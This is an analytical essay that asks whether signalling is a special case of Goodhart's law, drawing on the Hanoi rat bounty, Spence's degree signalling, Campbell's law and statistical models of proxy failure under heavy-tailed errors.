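# Goodhart's law and signalling: is signalling a special case of proxy failure?

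## What Goodhart's law and signalling each say

Goodhart's law is the claim that a measure tends to become a less reliable guide to what people chose it to measure once they start using it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made a similar remark about monetary policy in 1975, and writers now apply the law to school tests, hospital statistics and citation counts, among other things. Signalling is giving observable evidence of a hidden quality to someone who will act on it. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence analysed how job applicants use degrees as signals to employers, and in 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed an explanation of displays such as the tail a peacock shows a peahen.

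In both Goodhart's law and signalling, one party cannot see what it cares about and relies on something visible instead, and another party can gain by producing more of the visible thing. Whether signalling is a special case of Goodhart's law depends partly on evidence and partly on wording, because people have stated the law in several versions that make different claims.

### From a footnote about money to a general law

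Around 1970 the Bank of England asked Goodhart, then on its staff, to find out whether incomes and interest rates could predict how much money people would want to hold. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that the relationship looked stable, both for narrow money and for a broader measure that included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank preferred the broad measure as its main gauge. Within a couple of years the relationship for broad money had broken down, while the one for narrow money held. Similar relationships broke down in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and the one that broke down "most emphatically" was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred definition of money.

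Goodhart turned this into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia in 1975. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". In an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes the remark as a throwaway line based on "just some limited empirical observation", which seems fair. The observation covered a few turbulent years that included an oil shock. Goodhart blames much of the British breakdown on a rule change that led banks to compete for deposits by offering high interest rates. The British government published its first money targets only in 1976, so the broad measure had already failed as a favourite indicator before anyone made it an official target.

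The encyclopedia entry also gives a mechanism, which the footnote did not. Goodhart ties his law to the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships estimated under the old policy may not hold under the new one. People under a target have a reason to change what they do to meet it. Goodhart adds that the authorities, having announced a target, want to report success and so may overlook manipulation they notice.

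The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart, popularized the best-known wording of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." It appears in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), her paper on the auditing of British universities. According to Wikipedia's *Goodhart's law*, she was drawing on Keith Hoskin, who had written much the same thing a year earlier. Strathern's example was the 2.1, the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects a student to get a 2.1, the less it distinguishes one student from another. This example is very close to signalling, because graduates show their degree class to employers.

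Strathern's sentence is broader than Goodhart's 1975 remark, because it covers any measure, and it is also stricter. Goodhart wrote that regularities "tend to" collapse, whereas Strathern wrote that a targeted measure "ceases to be" a good one. Taken literally, Strathern's claim is false if even one targeted measure remains good. (In his memoir, however, Goodhart quotes himself as having written that the regularity "will collapse".) Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) remark in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that people have stretched the term so far that its meaning may have become ambiguous. For the comparison with signalling, it is safer to use the weaker reading, that the law describes a tendency with exceptions.

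### The Hanoi rat-tail bounty

A rat bounty in colonial Hanoi is an extreme example of this tendency. The historian Michael Vann, who came across the episode in the French colonial archives, described it to Gilbert (2018), in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*, and later to Franceschini, in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*. In 1902 French officials feared that bubonic plague would reach the city from southern China, and brown rats had settled in the new sewers. The municipal sewer workers refused to hunt rats underground and went on strike. The city then offered a bounty, paying about a cent for each tail to avoid having thousands of carcasses brought to city hall. Officials' daily tallies of rats killed rose from a few hundred to between 7,000 and 14,000 on many days, and once passed 20,000.

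After about three months, the officials learned that rats without tails were running around outside Hanoi. People were cutting off the tails and releasing the rats to breed. Villagers on the edge of the city had set up rat farms, and smugglers were bringing in rats from all over northern Vietnam.

A better-known story has the same plot with cobras in Delhi, but a columnist for *The Week* found no evidence that it happened (*Cobra skin and rat tails*, 2019). The rat story is real, though one detail, which the case does not depend on, is less certain. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2024), John, Caldwell and colleagues write that residents released their worthless rats when the programme ended and that the population surged. Vann's account to Gilbert does not include this.

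John and colleagues use Hanoi to define three terms that apply to money, schools and animals. The *goal* is what a person or process uses a measure to learn about or bring about, here a smaller rat population. The *proxy* is the observable quantity that stands in for the goal, here the number of tails. *Proxy failure* occurs when the proxy diverges from the goal because somebody rewards the proxy or selects on it. The divergence may be partial, so a measure can still be useful after proxy failure.

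On their account, there is pressure towards failure only when rewards or survival depend on the proxy and the proxy can be raised in ways that bypass the goal. A rat-catcher in Hanoi could kill a rat and hand in its tail, as the city intended. But he could also take the tail and spare the rat, which didn't help the city, or breed more rats, which made the problem worse. The same failure can occur without intent, because if evolution favours whatever raises a proxy, ways of raising it that bypass the goal can spread among animals that have no plan.

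### Campbell's law

The American social scientist Donald Campbell had been making a similar point since 1969, before Goodhart. The version people usually quote comes from a 1976 paper that a journal later reprinted (Campbell, 2011), in which he writes of "pessimistic laws". The more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the social process it was supposed to monitor.

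Campbell's police example shows how both an indicator and the administration of justice can be corrupted. When officials judge a police department by its clearance rate, the share of reported crimes that it solves, officers can corrupt the indicator by not recording complaints until they have solved them. They can also corrupt the administration of justice by offering a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he probably did not commit. In an experiment in Texarkana, private contractors whose pay depended on pupils' gains in test scores turned out to be teaching the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought such tests might well be good indicators so long as teachers were aiming at general competence. He took his evidence seriously but admitted that it was "predominantly anecdotal".

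In the short note *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different*, alexwlchan writes that Goodhart's law concerns the value of a measure, while Campbell's concerns the pressure and corruption that the measure causes. This is a useful rule of thumb, but it gives Campbell too little credit, since his first law already covers the loss of information. He adds the corruption to that loss. In Hanoi, the number of tails stopped showing how many rats had died, and the city was also paying people to breed rats.

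Information and waste need separate treatment in signalling, because a signal may still give the receiver exactly the information they want even when producing it uses a great deal of the sender's resources.

### Signals, senders and receivers

In Spence's model, an employer cannot tell before hiring which applicants will be productive. If a degree takes able people less effort than it takes everyone else, able people may find it worth getting while others do not. The employer can then sort applicants by their degrees, even if the university taught them nothing useful. Zahavi's example is the peacock, whose tail gets in his way and makes it harder for him to hide. Zahavi proposed that the tail is informative because it is a burden that a male in poor condition could not bear, an idea known as the handicap principle.

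The applicant and the peacock are *senders*, who display something, and the employer and the peahen are *receivers*, who act on what they see. A *signal* is an action or trait that informs a receiver about a hidden quality and that the sender produces, or evolution preserves, because of how receivers respond. A *cue* also informs a receiver, but it isn't produced or preserved for that reason. For example, a mouse can smell that a cat is nearby, but the cat doesn't give off its scent to inform the mouse and would do better without it.

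Cues can turn into signals. Suppose people go to university because a subject interests them, and employers notice how well graduates do. The degree is then a cue. Once people enrol because employers notice, the degree becomes a signal and also turns from a measure into a target. If Goodhart's law applies to any signalling, it should apply to this kind.

Some definitions of a signal are stricter. Under the one in the LessWrong forum's wiki, an action signals something only if people for whom that thing is true are more likely to perform it, or can perform it at lower cost, than everyone else. An action that liars and truth-tellers perform equally often and at equal cost would therefore not be a signal. The definition based on the receiver's response doesn't require a link with the truth, so it is better suited to asking whether signals stay informative. Under that definition, an *honest signal*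 is one that on average tracks the quality the receiver takes it to show. "Honest" here doesn't describe the sender's motives, and an honest signal can occasionally be faked.

Two further terms from game theory describe kinds of equilibrium, an outcome in which nobody can gain by changing their choice if everyone else keeps theirs. In a *separating equilibrium*, different types of sender choose different signals. Able applicants get the degree and the rest do not, so the employer can tell them apart. In a *pooling equilibrium*, all types send the same signal. If everybody gets the degree, the employer learns nothing from it, but an applicant may still be afraid to apply without one. Strathern's 2.1 is close to pooling once nearly every student gets it.

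A pooling equilibrium looks a lot like the case of the Hanoi rat tails, because the receiver keeps looking at something that is no longer informative. A separating equilibrium is quite different because the signal stays informative, even when able applicants spend years on a course they would never have taken for its own sake.

### How the two could be related

There are four relations worth considering.

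- Signalling falls inside Goodhart's law. Every case of signalling would then be a case of proxy failure. A signal that senders deliberately aim at, and that informs receivers as well as it ever did, would count against this.
- Goodhart's law falls inside signalling. Every proxy failure would then involve a sender displaying evidence to a receiver. The Hanoi bounty can pass for an example, since the seller of a tail offers it as evidence of a dead rat. The British banks of 1972 fit much less well. They were bidding for deposits to win market share, and were not trying to convince the Bank of England of anything.
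- The two overlap. Some signals fail as proxies and others do not, and some proxies fail although nobody is signalling.
- The two coincide. This needs both inclusions to hold, so a counterexample to either one is enough to defeat it.

One could add that the two have nothing in common, but the 2.1 makes that hard to believe.

Much of the disagreement about these options comes from confusing the claim that signals are *liable to* proxy failure with the claim that signalling is *a form of* proxy failure. The first doesn't imply the second. For example, a bounty on dead rats is liable to attract people who farm rats, but it is still a bounty if people bring in only wild ones.

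The phrase "special case of Goodhart's law" can mean two things. It can mean that signals are among the proxies to which the law applies, and so run the same risk of failure as test scores and clearance rates. Or it can mean that signalling is one of the failures that the law predicts. John and colleagues count signals as proxies, and peacock plumage is one of their examples. But in their summary of the cases from ecology, the signal is the proxy, the fitness of a mate or of offspring is the goal, and only "deceptive or runaway signalling" is the failure. They also insist that a pressure towards failure "does not guarantee failure", since other forces may constrain the proxy. This supports the first reading, but does not commit them to the view that a peacock's tail is already a case of proxy failure when it is an honest signal.

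The two claims also need different evidence. Examples of worthless diplomas and bluffing animals support the claim about liability, and the more common such cases are, the more serious the risk. However many there are, they can't establish that signalling is a form of proxy failure, because that claim covers honest signals as well. To defend it, someone would have to find a failure in honest signals too, and the most likely candidate is waste, such as the years spent on the degree or the energy spent growing the tail. But John and colleagues define proxy failure as a divergence between proxy and goal, and a wasteful signal need not diverge from any goal. The defender would have to argue that avoiding the waste was part of the goal, and say whose goal it was.

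## Arguments from definitions, for and against inclusion

One argument for treating signalling as a special case of Goodhart's law requires only a seller, a buyer and something the buyer cannot check, so it does not depend on waste.

### The used-car argument

Suppose the owner of a used car knows it is good and wants to convince a buyer. She shows him a mechanic's report, opens the bonnet and tries to be friendly. This is weak evidence, because a seller with a bad car would do the same. The buyer wonders whether the mechanic was honest and competent, and whether her friendliness is meant to lower his guard. If she notices his doubts and pushes harder, he trusts her less, since a dishonest seller would push too.

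The example comes from an essay on an internet forum, whose author thinks that signalling goes wrong for the reason Goodhart's law gives. A buyer rewards sellers who display a signal because it tends to accompany a quality he cannot see. A seller gains most by producing the signal as cheaply as she can, which may not require having the quality. So the more reward depends on a signal, the more reason sellers have to produce it without the quality. The essayist makes the same point about a man who is trying to lose weight. He weighs himself first thing in the morning, before drinking anything, and begins to drink less water during the day because this lowers his measured weight, even though it makes his health worse.

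This argument depends on the words "may not". Some signals are easiest to produce by having the quality they indicate. If a seller offers to pay for any repairs in the first year, and the buyer can enforce the offer, it costs the seller little when the car is good and a lot when it is bad. Rewarding that offer attracts mostly people with good cars. The essayist considers looking for signals that a dishonest seller would find harder to send, but treats the search as part of the problem, whereas in Spence's model of degrees such a signal solves it.

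One reader of the essay preferred the more modest claim that signalling is just another domain where Goodhart's law applies. In this reader's view, the two are alike because both arise where people have to rely on proxies, but that does not make them equivalent. The essayist agreed and said the title, which claimed more, was tongue-in-cheek. So neither of them was defending the view that signalling is a form of proxy failure. The used-car argument supports the claim that signals are liable to proxy failure well.

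### Dropping the effort to signal

The essayist also concludes that if attention to a signal corrupts it, an honest person should stop attending to it. The seller should tell the buyer that she knows the car is good, that he has no way of knowing whether to trust her, and that he should ask for whatever he needs to decide. Then she should answer his questions without trying to persuade him. The evidence will come out anyway, and much that would be hard work for a crook will be easy for her. If no deal is possible, they will both find out sooner. But she has to be willing to let him leave believing the worst.

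This advice can fail, which is evidence against the claim that aiming at a signal always makes it less informative. One reader pointed out that a liar only has to appear good, while an honest person has to be good and appear good as well. If the honest person stops trying to appear good, the liar will still try. Suppose most owners of good cars have them inspected. A seller who skips the inspection then looks like the owner of a bad car, however frank she is. Even if she arranges an inspection purely to impress the buyer, he can learn something from it that he can't learn from her frankness.

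Refusing to signal can also become a signal. Another reader recalled a description of the upper class as people who avoid display because it would suggest they had something to prove, and who take great care to give boring parties and serve bland food. Once a group treats visible effort as a bad sign, its members start competing to look effortless, under more complicated rules. The essayist agreed, and compared this to a beginner's mistake in statistics, confusing unrelated variables with variables that move in opposite directions. The advice was to be indifferent to signals, but people who try to follow it may end up avoiding them, which takes just as much attention.

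Some people cannot opt out of signalling. One reader described a woman who ran workshops and had a client complain that her car was too cheap for someone in her position.

Elmore, in *Virtue signaling is sometimes the best or the only metric we have*, argues that when people stop offering proof of their good qualities, others lose a way of deciding whom to trust. Elmore thinks the best signals of virtue are hard to fake, and does not defend cheap talk. Being vegan takes forethought and regular social sacrifices, so it is some evidence that a person cares about animals. If a committed vegan gives up the diet because she concludes there are better ways to help animals, the change may be good for animals, but it makes her harder to distinguish from someone who never cared.

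When questioned, the essayist conceded that the seller who drops all effort is still signalling when seen from outside, and that the phrase describes how the approach feels to her. Her claim then amounts to advice about one's state of mind. It may be good advice, since people who are obviously trying to make an impression often make a bad one. But Goodhart's law concerns what receivers reward, and one seller's change of attitude doesn't alter that. If buyers come to prefer candid sellers, people with bad cars will have a reason to learn to sound candid.

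### Regulators and agents

The used-car argument doesn't settle whether a signal is literally a proxy in the sense that matters for Goodhart's law. John and colleagues say that it is. Their framework consists of a goal, a proxy, a *regulator* that pursues the goal, and *agents*, which are the people, animals or things that the regulator rewards or selects. Neither the regulator nor the agents have to be conscious. John and colleagues define a proxy as an output or property of an agent that the regulator uses to approximate the goal, and they add in their glossary that in biology this may be "a cue or signal".

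They think regulators can hardly do without proxies, for three reasons. Regulators usually cannot observe the goal directly. They cannot foresee all the consequences of what the agents do. They also have to choose consistently, which means ranking the options on something like a single scale. A firm with two hundred applications and one vacancy has all three problems.

The bounty in Hanoi and the peacock are both examples of theirs, and a job applicant fits the same scheme easily.

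| | Rat bounty | Job applicant | Peacock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The city government | The employer | Peahens |
| Goal | Fewer rats | Productive staff | Healthy offspring |
| Agents | Residents | Applicants | Peacocks |
| Proxy | Rat tails | A degree | Plumage |
| Reward | Money | A job | Mating |
| A way to get the proxy without serving the goal | Breeding rats | Paying someone to write one's essays | Growing a showier tail without being any healthier |

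A peahen has no goal in the ordinary sense. John and colleagues say she behaves as if she were trying to have fit offspring, and they use the word "goal" because avoiding it would be laborious.

Their theory consists of three propositions. First, a regulator typically uses a proxy to pursue its goal. Second, using the proxy to reward or select agents creates pressure for the proxy to diverge from the goal. Third, the two will diverge unless something in the system counterbalances or constrains that pressure.

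The pressure exists because the proxy and the goal rarely have all the same causes. A student can work hard at a useful subject, which improves both her grades and her value to an employer. She can learn a trade in her spare time, which makes her more valuable but does nothing for her grades. Or she can buy her essays, which improves only her grades. Employers who reward good degrees hope to encourage hard work, but they also make buying essays more attractive and may draw time away from learning a trade. John and colleagues add that higher stakes increase the pressure. They also expect that in more complex systems, the best way to raise the proxy is less likely to be the best way to serve the goal. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested it rigorously.

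Spence's model is hard to fit into this account. If the university teaches nothing useful, no route to a degree makes an applicant more productive, so every route bypasses the employer's goal, just as breeding rats bypassed the city's. Yet the degree can still separate able applicants from the rest. The city wanted people to kill rats, whereas Spence's employer wants to find out which applicants are already able, and an action can be excellent evidence of a quality without helping to produce it.

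The framework can accommodate this through its last proposition, if one treats the difference in cost between able and less able applicants as the constraint that limits the pressure. But then honest and dishonest signals both count as proxies under pressure, and differ in that the honest ones never fail. Signals fall under Goodhart's law whatever the evidence shows, because the glossary's definition includes them. Such a broad definition is useful because it encourages anyone who finds a reliable signal to ask what keeps it reliable, but it cannot show that signals usually, or even often, fail.

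John and colleagues' article appeared with commentaries from other disciplines. Braganza, John and colleagues (2024) reply in *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity* that the commentaries confirm that all these cases reflect one core phenomenon. That seems too strong, because commentators who recognise the pattern in their own fields have shown only that the vocabulary is convenient, not that the same mechanism operates in both peahens and personnel departments.

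### Narrower readings of the law

Those who want to keep signalling out can begin by making the law smaller. The writer Dan Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, goes back to Goodhart's original sentence about statistical regularities and argues that Strathern's version lost a lot when it replaced "statistical regularity" with "measure". A thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, and the temperature remains a perfectly good measure of what the thermostat is controlling. Somebody who wants to eliminate smallpox can target the number of infections without making that number any less relevant. What Goodhart noticed, on Davies's reading, is a problem with making policy by means of proxies for the internal state of a complex system, when nobody can observe that state directly. (Davies remembers the proxy as the narrow measure of money, whereas Goodhart's memoir blames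 the broad one, but the argument works with either.)

Davies later drew the line more sharply in *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, which says that Goodhart's law applies to intermediate measures but not to outputs, which people care about for their own sake, or inputs, which they care about because they have to pay for them. Goodhart could hardly have opposed targets in general, since he advised on the 1989 New Zealand law that began modern inflation targeting. Davies's earlier post describes "gaming the system" as a much more general and complicated phenomenon than the single problem Goodhart identified.

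Davies does not discuss signalling, but a degree is clearly an intermediate measure under this reading, because the employer uses it as an indirect guide to a hidden quality of the applicant. The words "for control purposes" might still exclude signalling. A central bank that targets the money supply wants to steer the economy, but an employer reading a CV may not want to steer anybody, and a peahen is not trying to control the number of healthy peacocks. If the law covers only control, a forged diploma is an example of gaming but not of Goodhart's law, and signalling and the law are related, but neither is a special case of the other.

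This is probably what Goodhart meant in 1975, but it is harder to defend as a rule for classifying cases. In a comment on Davies's second post, a reader objected that nobody can count smallpox cases, only the cases that doctors detect or report. An official can lower that number by testing less or by threatening people who report cases. Almost every output becomes an intermediate measure once somebody has a reason to tamper with the counting. Whether anyone is trying to control behaviour is no better a test. Employers who pay graduates more will draw people to university whether or not they mean to, and this puts pressure on the relationship between degrees and ability just as a deliberate policy would. It would be odd if the law applied to one employer and not another only because their intentions differed.

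A related objection concerns the category that signalling would fall under if it counted as a case of Goodhart's law. The researcher Scott Garrabrant divides the law into four variants, one of which, "adversarial" Goodhart, covers agents who exploit a proxy for their own ends. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this category is too broad to be much use, although its author later decides that it is worth keeping if someone can subdivide it. The category includes, for example, a worker who turns down a small pay rise because it would take her over a threshold at which the tax on her whole income goes from 10 to 15 per cent. It also includes executives at Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, who received bonuses for reporting high earnings and inflated their earnings statements. Both the worker and the executives are responding to a badly designed incentive, but only the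 executives are trying to make anyone believe something false. Calling signalling "adversarial Goodhart" therefore leaves out most of what makes it signalling. Manheim, who had developed the scheme with Garrabrant, replied that they had acknowledged that this category was less clear than the others.

The same post gives two possible definitions of Goodhart's law, and the choice between them matters more for signalling than the category's name does. On the looser definition, people who pursue a goal through an imperfect proxy will often fall short of that goal. On the stricter one, which the author prefers, they fall short by more than the proxy's original imperfection would explain. Suppose that one graduate in ten turns out to be a poor employee, and that this was just as true before employers began to reward degrees. The looser definition covers this case because the degree is an imperfect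 signal. It also covers nearly every other signal, so it makes inclusion easy to prove, but only by counting ordinary error as Goodhart's law. The stricter definition leaves the case out because rewarding degrees has not made them less accurate. John and colleagues' definition of proxy failure excludes the case too, because it requires the reward to have caused the proxy to diverge from the goal.

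### The receiver's loss and the sender's strategy

A more basic objection is that Goodhart's law and signalling are different kinds of thing. The law describes a loss a receiver suffers when a measure stops being reliable. Signalling is something a sender does, and it can cause that loss.

The two parties can also judge the same event differently. When a crook sells a bad car with a forged inspection report, the buyer's proxy has failed but the seller's signal has worked. John and colleagues allow for this, since they say that any claim of failure refers to the regulator's goal, not the agent's. In *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, a commentary on their article, Pernu (2024) adds that failure means an outcome does not match what somebody wanted, so it matters who wanted it. Pernu describes the regulator and the agent as two control systems, each adjusting to the other,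 and holds that one can say which controls the other only from the standpoint of some larger system. His example is addiction, which looks like a failure in light of the person's long-term plans, although the brain's dopamine system is working as it should.

This objection is sound, and it means that signalling can't simply be equated with proxy failure. But proxy failure also harms honest senders. Once forged reports are common, the owner of a good car can no longer convince anyone with a genuine report, and she may have to sell at the price of a bad car. Honest senders need the link between signal and quality as much as receivers do. They would gain if reports became harder to forge, and may be willing to pay for that.

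Whether waste can count as proxy failure also depends on whose standpoint we take. If applicants spend years on a course that teaches them nothing, the degree has still not failed from the employer's standpoint, because the employer was looking for able people and found them. The peahen's case is less clear, because her sons may inherit a burdensome tail along with whatever quality it signals. Some of the harm then falls on the offspring she is, in effect, trying to provide for.

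One could count the applicants' lost years as a proxy failure by treating the whole labour market as the regulator, with the goal of matching people to jobs efficiently. The framework permits this, since John and colleagues let markets act as regulators and discuss profit as an imperfect proxy for the welfare of society. But the claim would then be that sorting people by degrees serves society badly, which could be true even if no degree ever misled an employer. That is a serious complaint about signalling, but it differs from Goodhart's complaint about the money supply. Anyone who calls both proxy failure should at least say that the regulator has changed.

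### The inclusion reversed

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) reverses the argument and explains Goodhart's law by signalling. The paper is about how AI companies show that their work benefits society, but its account of signals is general. It starts from a simple game. One player sees whether a coin has landed heads or tails and sends one of two messages to another player, who has not seen the coin and has to guess. At first neither message means anything. If both players gain whenever the guess is right, then trial and error, or the survival of those who communicate well, will usually lead to a shared convention. The meaning of a message depends on how senders and receivers use it, and it can change when their use changes.

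Rosenstock treats Goodhart's law as one of the predictable ways in which meaning changes. A measure is a "publicly recognized signal" that people adopted because it was once a strong signal. When the system begins to reward the signal, and the reward can in principle be separated from the content, people who seek the reward erode the meaning. On this view, the law is a result within the theory of signals, and proxy failure happens to some signals in some conditions.

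One advantage of this approach is that receivers can respond. Strathern's sentence covers only what happens to the measure. Rosenstock asks what a shopper does after buying a bag of rice labelled 5 kg that turns out to weigh 2 kg. The shopper concludes that this shopkeeper is a cheat, not that "5 kg" means 2 kg, and goes on trusting labels elsewhere. If a great many labels were false, shoppers would stop relying on them, and sellers would no longer profit from falsifying them. Large-scale deception therefore tends to undermine itself. Small deceptions last longer, especially when the terms are vague or the change is gradual, as when manufacturers slowly shrink a product and keep the price the same. By the time shoppers have adjusted, the manufacturer may have shrunk it again.

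This account goes beyond the claim that measures go bad when targeted, because it predicts that some signals will survive being rewarded and suggests where to look for them. Rosenstock says a signal can be protected by being hard to fake or costly to send, and treats these as two ways of looking at the same safeguard.

Rosenstock's broad definition of a signal weakens the argument. It covers any observable output that carries information others can use, whether or not the sender intended to convey anything. It therefore includes cues, such as the smell of a cat that warns a mouse. Under this definition, every measure is a signal almost automatically, just as every signal is a proxy under John and colleagues' glossary. Someone who adopted both definitions could say that "signal" and "proxy" are two names for the same things. Even then, it would not follow that signalling is a failure or that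 every failure is an act of signalling, because the definitions don't determine which signals or proxies fail.

If cues do not count as signals, the reversed inclusion, that proxy failure is a special case of signalling, could be false. The British banks of the early 1970s count against it because they were not signalling to the Bank of England. A defender might reply that the Bank was at least reading their behaviour as if it were a message. But when somebody picks the highest of many noisy scores and the winner is less good than its score suggested, that reply fails because there is no sender to misread.

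## Proxy failure where nobody is signalling

Suppose a plant breeder grows a thousand lines of wheat and keeps the one with the highest yield. Yield depends partly on what the line has inherited, which is what she cares about, and partly on the luck of its plot, such as better soil or fewer slugs. The line she keeps is probably good, but it will probably yield less next year, when its plot is unlikely to be as lucky. Its yield, the proxy she selected on, overstated its inherited quality, even though no signalling was involved.

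If this is an example of Goodhart's law, the law covers cases without signalling, so proxy failure and signalling cannot be the same thing. Some people would call this example ordinary bad luck instead, but other failures without a sender are harder to dismiss that way.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant turned Garrabrant's four variants of the law into simple models. They start with a single actor, the regulator, who cannot see how well each possible state of the world serves the goal and so accepts only the states in which the proxy is above some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimising this way makes the statistical relationship between proxy and goal collapse.

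The breeder's problem is *regressional*. Her proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the four effects because it affects every inexact measure.

An *extremal* failure occurs when selection leads into a region where the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal does not hold. One of their examples is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was designed for. An insurer who estimates storm damage from its readings will do well in ordinary weather. But the highest readings may be far too low, and an insurer who looks only at those will see mostly wrong ones. The same failure can happen with a perfect instrument if someone has fitted a straight line to a curve that looked straight over the range they had seen.

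In a *causal* failure, the regulator's action on the world breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. If someone builds enough windmills where the wind is strongest, the wind there may drop, even if the original model of the wind was correct. A teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking may raise their scores on two tests but make each test a poorer guide to the other, because the pupils now differ less in a skill that affects both. A regulator can also tamper with the measure directly, as the man in the used-car essay does when he drinks less water to lower his weight. This is hard to describe even as signalling to himself, because he already knows about the water and there is nobody else to mislead.

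Only the *adversarial* mechanism needs a second party with goals of its own. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the regulator's score contains an error, and another agent arranges things so that the error favours him. For example, a city might score building plans with a formula that overrates glass. A glass manufacturer who helps draw up the shortlist can make sure that the plans with the most glass all use his products, so the highest-scoring plan, which the city picks, will probably use them. In other models the regulator rewards people for pursuing the proxy, as Hanoi did, and they can then do damage through any of the other three mechanisms.

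Goodhart tied his law to the way people respond to policy, so a purist could object that he never had wheat or wind gauges in mind. Even on that historical reading, where the law applies only if people react, those people need not be signalling, and the British banks of the early 1970s were not.

### A noisy score

Let V be the inherited quality of a line of wheat, X the luck of its plot, and U = V + X the yield the breeder records. Suppose V and X are independent, so good lines are no luckier than bad ones, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. An average line on an average plot then scores 0.

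One line scores 3, a result that only about 17 lines in 1,000 would match or beat. How good is it? V and X have the same distribution and the breeder knows only their sum, so on average each accounts for half of it. The expected value of V is 1.5. More generally:

expected V = U × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

If the plots were more even and the variance of X were only 0.25, the expected value of V would be 2.4.

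The score is unbiased over the whole field because good and bad luck cancel out, but it overstates quality by 1.5 on average among lines that score 3. It is also worse at distinguishing good lines from slightly better ones among high scorers. The correlation between U and V is about 0.71 across the field, but only about 0.31 among lines that score above 3.

Nobody has gamed anything, but if the breeder plants the line again, with fresh luck, its expected yield is only 1.5. She was still right to choose it, because each extra point of yield raises expected quality by half a point, though she would be wrong to promise farmers a yield of 3.

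The stricter definition of Goodhart's law requires a shortfall larger than the proxy's original imperfection would explain. The wheat example does not meet it, because the formula for V was the same before she began selecting. The windmill example does, because building windmills changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Noise can also do far more harm than it does in the wheat example, depending on how often it is extreme.

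### Why the tails matter

A distribution has a *heavy tail* if very large values are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. Wealth has a heavy tail, unlike height. If the breeder's errors are normally distributed, a line usually needs both high quality and good luck to reach a very high score. But if a clerk occasionally misplaces a decimal point, a yield ten times higher than any other in the book is almost certainly a recording error, and the breeder can learn almost nothing about the wheat from it.

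*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. Suppose the noise is independent of the goal V and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the threshold for selection rises, the expected V of the cases that pass it falls back to the overall average of V, so extreme selection does no better than picking at random. If instead the noise has a light enough tail and V has no upper limit, the expected V rises without limit. Outcomes worse than random selection are also possible.

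El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of the law, in which pushing the proxy further does not help the goal, from a strong version, in which it harms the goal. They look at the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scores only. As that selection narrows, the correlation falls to about zero in the weak version and becomes negative in the strong version.

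Even when the errors are unrelated to the goal, a negative correlation can, surprisingly, arise because a worse line needs a bigger error to reach the threshold. Under a power law, which is one kind of heavy tail, the bigger an error has to be, the further it tends to overshoot. Suppose that quality lies between 0 and 1, the threshold is 10, and the density of errors falls as the fifth power of their size. A line of quality 1 needs an error of at least 9, and scores 13 on average if it gets one. A line of quality 0 needs an error of at least 10, and then scores 13.3 on average. Among the lines that pass, the worse ones therefore have slightly higher scores on average.

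El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective one should be when using a proxy. If errors follow a power law and the goal is bounded, a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 with the goal becomes risky once one selects fewer than about the top half. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14 per cent. If the errors are normal, their formula for the same correlation of 0.99 allows one to select about one case in 50 billion before the proxy loses much of its value. The stricter limits don't apply everywhere. In one calculation where the goal also followed a power law, the harm began only at about one in four million. Evidently, two proxies can have the same correlation with a goal and behave very differently among the highest-scoring cases.

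They also simulated a choice among 100,000 versions of a system that recommends content to a user. The measure correctly captured the user's original taste but underestimated how far that taste would drift towards whatever the system showed. Although the measure's correlation with the true goal was 0.8, the version that scored highest on the measure achieved 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best version. The simulated user was not trying to fool anyone, though the simulation is deliberately simple and proves nothing about real recommendation systems.

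### Errors that depend on the goal

Most of these results assume that errors are independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. Dropping it changes little when goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error. The goal keeps rising as selection tightens, while its correlation with the proxy among the top scores falls towards zero. They call this *benign* Goodhart. If better cases also tend to have larger errors, that correlation is higher but the expected goal is lower, so a proxy can be more informative by this measure but less useful for selection.

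The result is much worse when bad cases produce the big errors. Suppose that poor wheat grows patchily, and the breeder estimates each line's yield from one square metre. The highest estimate may well come from a lucky patch of a poor line. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of this kind, the goal's expected value falls towards its lowest possible value as selection tightens. It falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail, because a large error is then even stronger evidence of a low goal value.

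El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a still worse case, in which errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal. A routine check of their average and spread would not reveal the problem. But the errors have a heavier tail at lower levels of the goal, so the expected goal eventually falls without limit.

| Goal | Error | Expected goal under ever tighter selection |
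|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent of the goal | Keeps rising |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Exponential, independent | Rises, then stays flat |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Power law, independent | Rises, then falls back to its average |
| Exponential, never below 0 | Power law, larger when the goal is low | Falls towards 0 |
| No lower limit | Power law, heaviest tail when the goal is worst | Falls without limit |

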